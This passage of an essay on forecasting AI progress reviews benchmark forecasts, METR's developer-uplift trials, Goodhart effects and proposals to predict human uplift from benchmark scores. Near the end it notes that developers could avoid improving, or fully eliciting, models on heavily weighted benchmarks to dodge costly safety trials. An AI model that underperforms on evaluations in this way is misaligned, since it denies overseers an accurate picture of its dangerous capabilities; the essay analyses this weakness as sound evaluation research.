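| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so each result favors the specialists' view of AI progress by that factor. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the same general progress raised all four scores. The specialists also gave each result less than a 50% chance.

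The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Their accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The tournament therefore gives little reason to think that someone who predicted the scores well will also estimate the danger well.

### Benchmarks and risk ratings in 2025

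AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict benchmark scores and risk ratings for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
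| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, though OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath around the time people answered. The forecasts were furthest off on hacking. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

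The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, which then had four levels from low to critical. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of those forecasts is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to measure skill, but the benchmark forecasts clearly came out closer.

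Epoch AI thinks respondents missed the biological rating mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. The rating doesn't establish this, because OpenAI had first treated a model as High in biology as a precaution. Active Site's laboratory trial later found no clear benefit. Someone who gave a 30% chance may have been right about the models but misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be.

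Practical effects can also exceed expectations. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, because they interpret the scores differently.

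### Developers who were slower with AI

While scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI made programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor.

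The developers defined each task before the coin toss, so using AI could not change what counted as finishing it. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

| Source | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
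| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

On average, a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, whereas the developers had expected 46. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, so people's impressions of working with AI are a poor check on what test scores seem to imply.

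Earlier trials, with tasks written for the experiment, had found the opposite. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 96 Google engineers completed one complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide confidence interval. The two results are compatible, because AI may help more with a set task than with code that a developer already knows well.

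*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeat trials might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The 95% range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking almost three times as long. METR's trial is therefore good evidence that rising scores and expert opinion can mislead, but weak evidence about programmers in general. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, warn against concluding that AI is not useful elsewhere or that later models would not help these developers.

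### How the trial method weakened

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones (the speed-ups of roughly 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier). The interval around each estimate included zero.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even when paid, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

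Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer holds back 30 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 7%. As AI becomes more useful, people hold back more of those tasks, so the trial can miss the improvement it is meant to detect.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In May 2026, METR distinguished uplift on people's old tasks, uplift on their new tasks, and the change in the value of their work. For example, a developer without AI might spend 36 hours a week on features and four on small scripts. If AI makes the scripts ten times as fast to write but doesn't speed up the features, the speed-up on the old tasks is only 1.1 times. If the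 developer then splits the 40-hour week equally between the two, the same work would have taken 220 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5 times. The value of the work has probably grown much less than that, because the developer would not have thought the extra scripts worth writing by hand.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR was skeptical that the gain was that large, and the 2025 trial supports that skepticism.

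METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

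This design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but it measures only the difference between two models. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but the 1.5 is an assumption that the pilot cannot test. The pilot also uses one set task with an easily measured result, the kind of simplification the 2025 trial avoided. Even so, the newer evidence suggests that a forecaster who used the 2025 slowdown to dismiss later gains in coding scores would have been wrong.

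### Why trends and scores mislead

A new training method can break a trend. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models. Then in mid-2022 Google's Minerva, which had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, raised the best score from 7% to 50%. The paper's warning about size was reasonable, but it did not estimate how soon someone would find a better method. Reasoning models later broke other trends in the same way.

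A forecast made just before such a change can prove badly wrong within months. The tournament's superforecasters, in first-round forecasts made around the time Minerva appeared, gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

A score can also rise because developers optimize for the test. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Suppose the size of the projects that models can handle has so far doubled with each 10-point gain on a benchmark. A company trains its next model on questions similar to the benchmark's and gains 20 points, of which 15 come from familiarity with the format. A forecaster using the old relationship would expect the model to handle projects four times as large, but the other 5 points correspond to only about a 1.4-fold increase.

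Companies have a clear incentive to optimize for benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often leads its model announcements with SWE-bench Verified and that some people's job is to raise the score. Several survey respondents expected this pressure to raise the score quickly, but the median forecast for that benchmark was too high. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much optimization inflates scores.

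Test tasks are also tidier than real ones. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether a software repair works, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that recent AI agents made and that passed those tests. A model that scores 80% might therefore produce acceptable repairs for only about 40% of the problems. Developers' optimizing for the benchmark could be part of the reason, but maintainers could reject just as many repairs from a model that had never trained for it.

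The gap persists among newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

Forecasters are similarly biased towards tidy tasks, because they need outcomes that anyone can check. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions from January of that year. By mid-August, AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But the author found no documented case of AI organizing a child's birthday party on its own, although it seemed able to do every part, and thought a wedding for 100 guests was still far beyond AI. The author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but noted that tasks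 that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI.

Finally, a score may measure a step that does not limit the outcome. If AI speeds up a share *p* of someone's work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a developer's time. Doubling the speed of that part makes the whole job 1.18 times as fast, and a tenfold speedup makes the whole job only 1.37 times as fast. So a large gain on a coding benchmark could have little practical effect. If a later model can also test, review and plan, so that AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the whole job becomes 5.3 times as fast. This could happen even if coding scores had hardly moved, and someone used to small benefits would underestimate the change.

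### When can a score stand in for harm?

Doctors have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for slower outcomes such as death. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of these drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over about ten months, the drugs more than doubled the death rate, with 63 deaths among the 755 patients who took them and 26 among the 743 who took a placebo.

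In 1989, the year of the trial's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once its value is known, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve the prediction. The extra heartbeats met the first condition but failed the second, because the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the number of extra beats did not capture.

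For AI, the score takes the place of the surrogate, and the choice of model takes the place of the treatment. The criterion becomes

P(harm | score, model) = P(harm | score).

Once we know a model's score, knowing which model it is should not change our estimate of harm. Two models that both score 60% on a hacking test should be equally dangerous, even if one had practiced on similar questions and the other is better at long attacks. Few scores are likely to meet this standard. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored alike on several nearly saturated hacking benchmarks but not on newer tests.

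Harm also depends on who can use a model, what it costs and which safeguards it has. To apply the criterion realistically, evaluators would hold these conditions fixed and test whether a score predicts uplift equally well for every model. A strong correlation is not enough, because scores and uplift could have risen together over past generations and the next training method could still raise only the scores.

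### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

One way to improve a surrogate is to combine several measurements. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) compares methods for doing this in simulations and with data from a randomized trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose something similar for AI. They define uplift, *U*, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Researchers would measure *U* in trials of several models and then fit

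*U* = *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ,

where each *B* is a benchmark score and each *β* is the weight that best fits the trial results. For a new model, they would put its scores into the formula and get a predicted uplift in hours instead of months. They would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the prediction passed a level set in advance.

This would be much better than choosing a worrying score by intuition, and it would give researchers a reason to create benchmarks that predict uplift. But Vaccaro and colleagues don't fit the formula they propose, and the published trials provide very little data. Their table contains only nine uplift ratios, seven of them from Anthropic.

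The same model can also have very different ratios. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table lists 2.1 from the report Anthropic issued with the model, 1.5 from a later trial with the same kind of planning task, and 1.32 from another task. The formula would predict one number for all three because the model's benchmark scores stay the same. Small samples may explain some of the variation. Researchers could fit a separate formula for each task, but that would leave even fewer results for each one.

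With so few trials, a formula that uses many benchmarks could fit past results closely by chance. Most scores rise together, so the data could not show which ones deserve the most weight. A new model may score higher than any model in the trials, so its predicted uplift would be an extrapolation. A saturated benchmark cannot register further gains. If companies know that a high predicted uplift will trigger an expensive trial, they have a reason not to improve their models on the most heavily weighted benchmarks, or not to fully elicit their models' abilities on them.

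The trials also have weaknesses. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies. The researchers described models that changed during a study, everyday AI use that made it hard to maintain a comparison group without AI, and participants whose skill with AI kept improving. If the trials measure uplift badly, the formula's predictions will reproduce those errors.

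Because these trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking how closely uplift on the stand-in tracks uplift on the task of concern, with a minimum correlation of 0.25. That minimum is low, because a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Nobody can measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, so researchers would have to check the method on less dangerous ones and assume that the result carries over.

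The choice of trials used to fit a formula could matter more than the choice of benchmarks. AI greatly improved novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer, but gave them no clear benefit in Active Site's laboratory trial. A formula fitted only to computer tasks would have predicted a large benefit in the laboratory. Before a company uses such a formula to argue that a model is safe, researchers should publish its predictions for several new trials, including hands-on ones, and compare them with the results.
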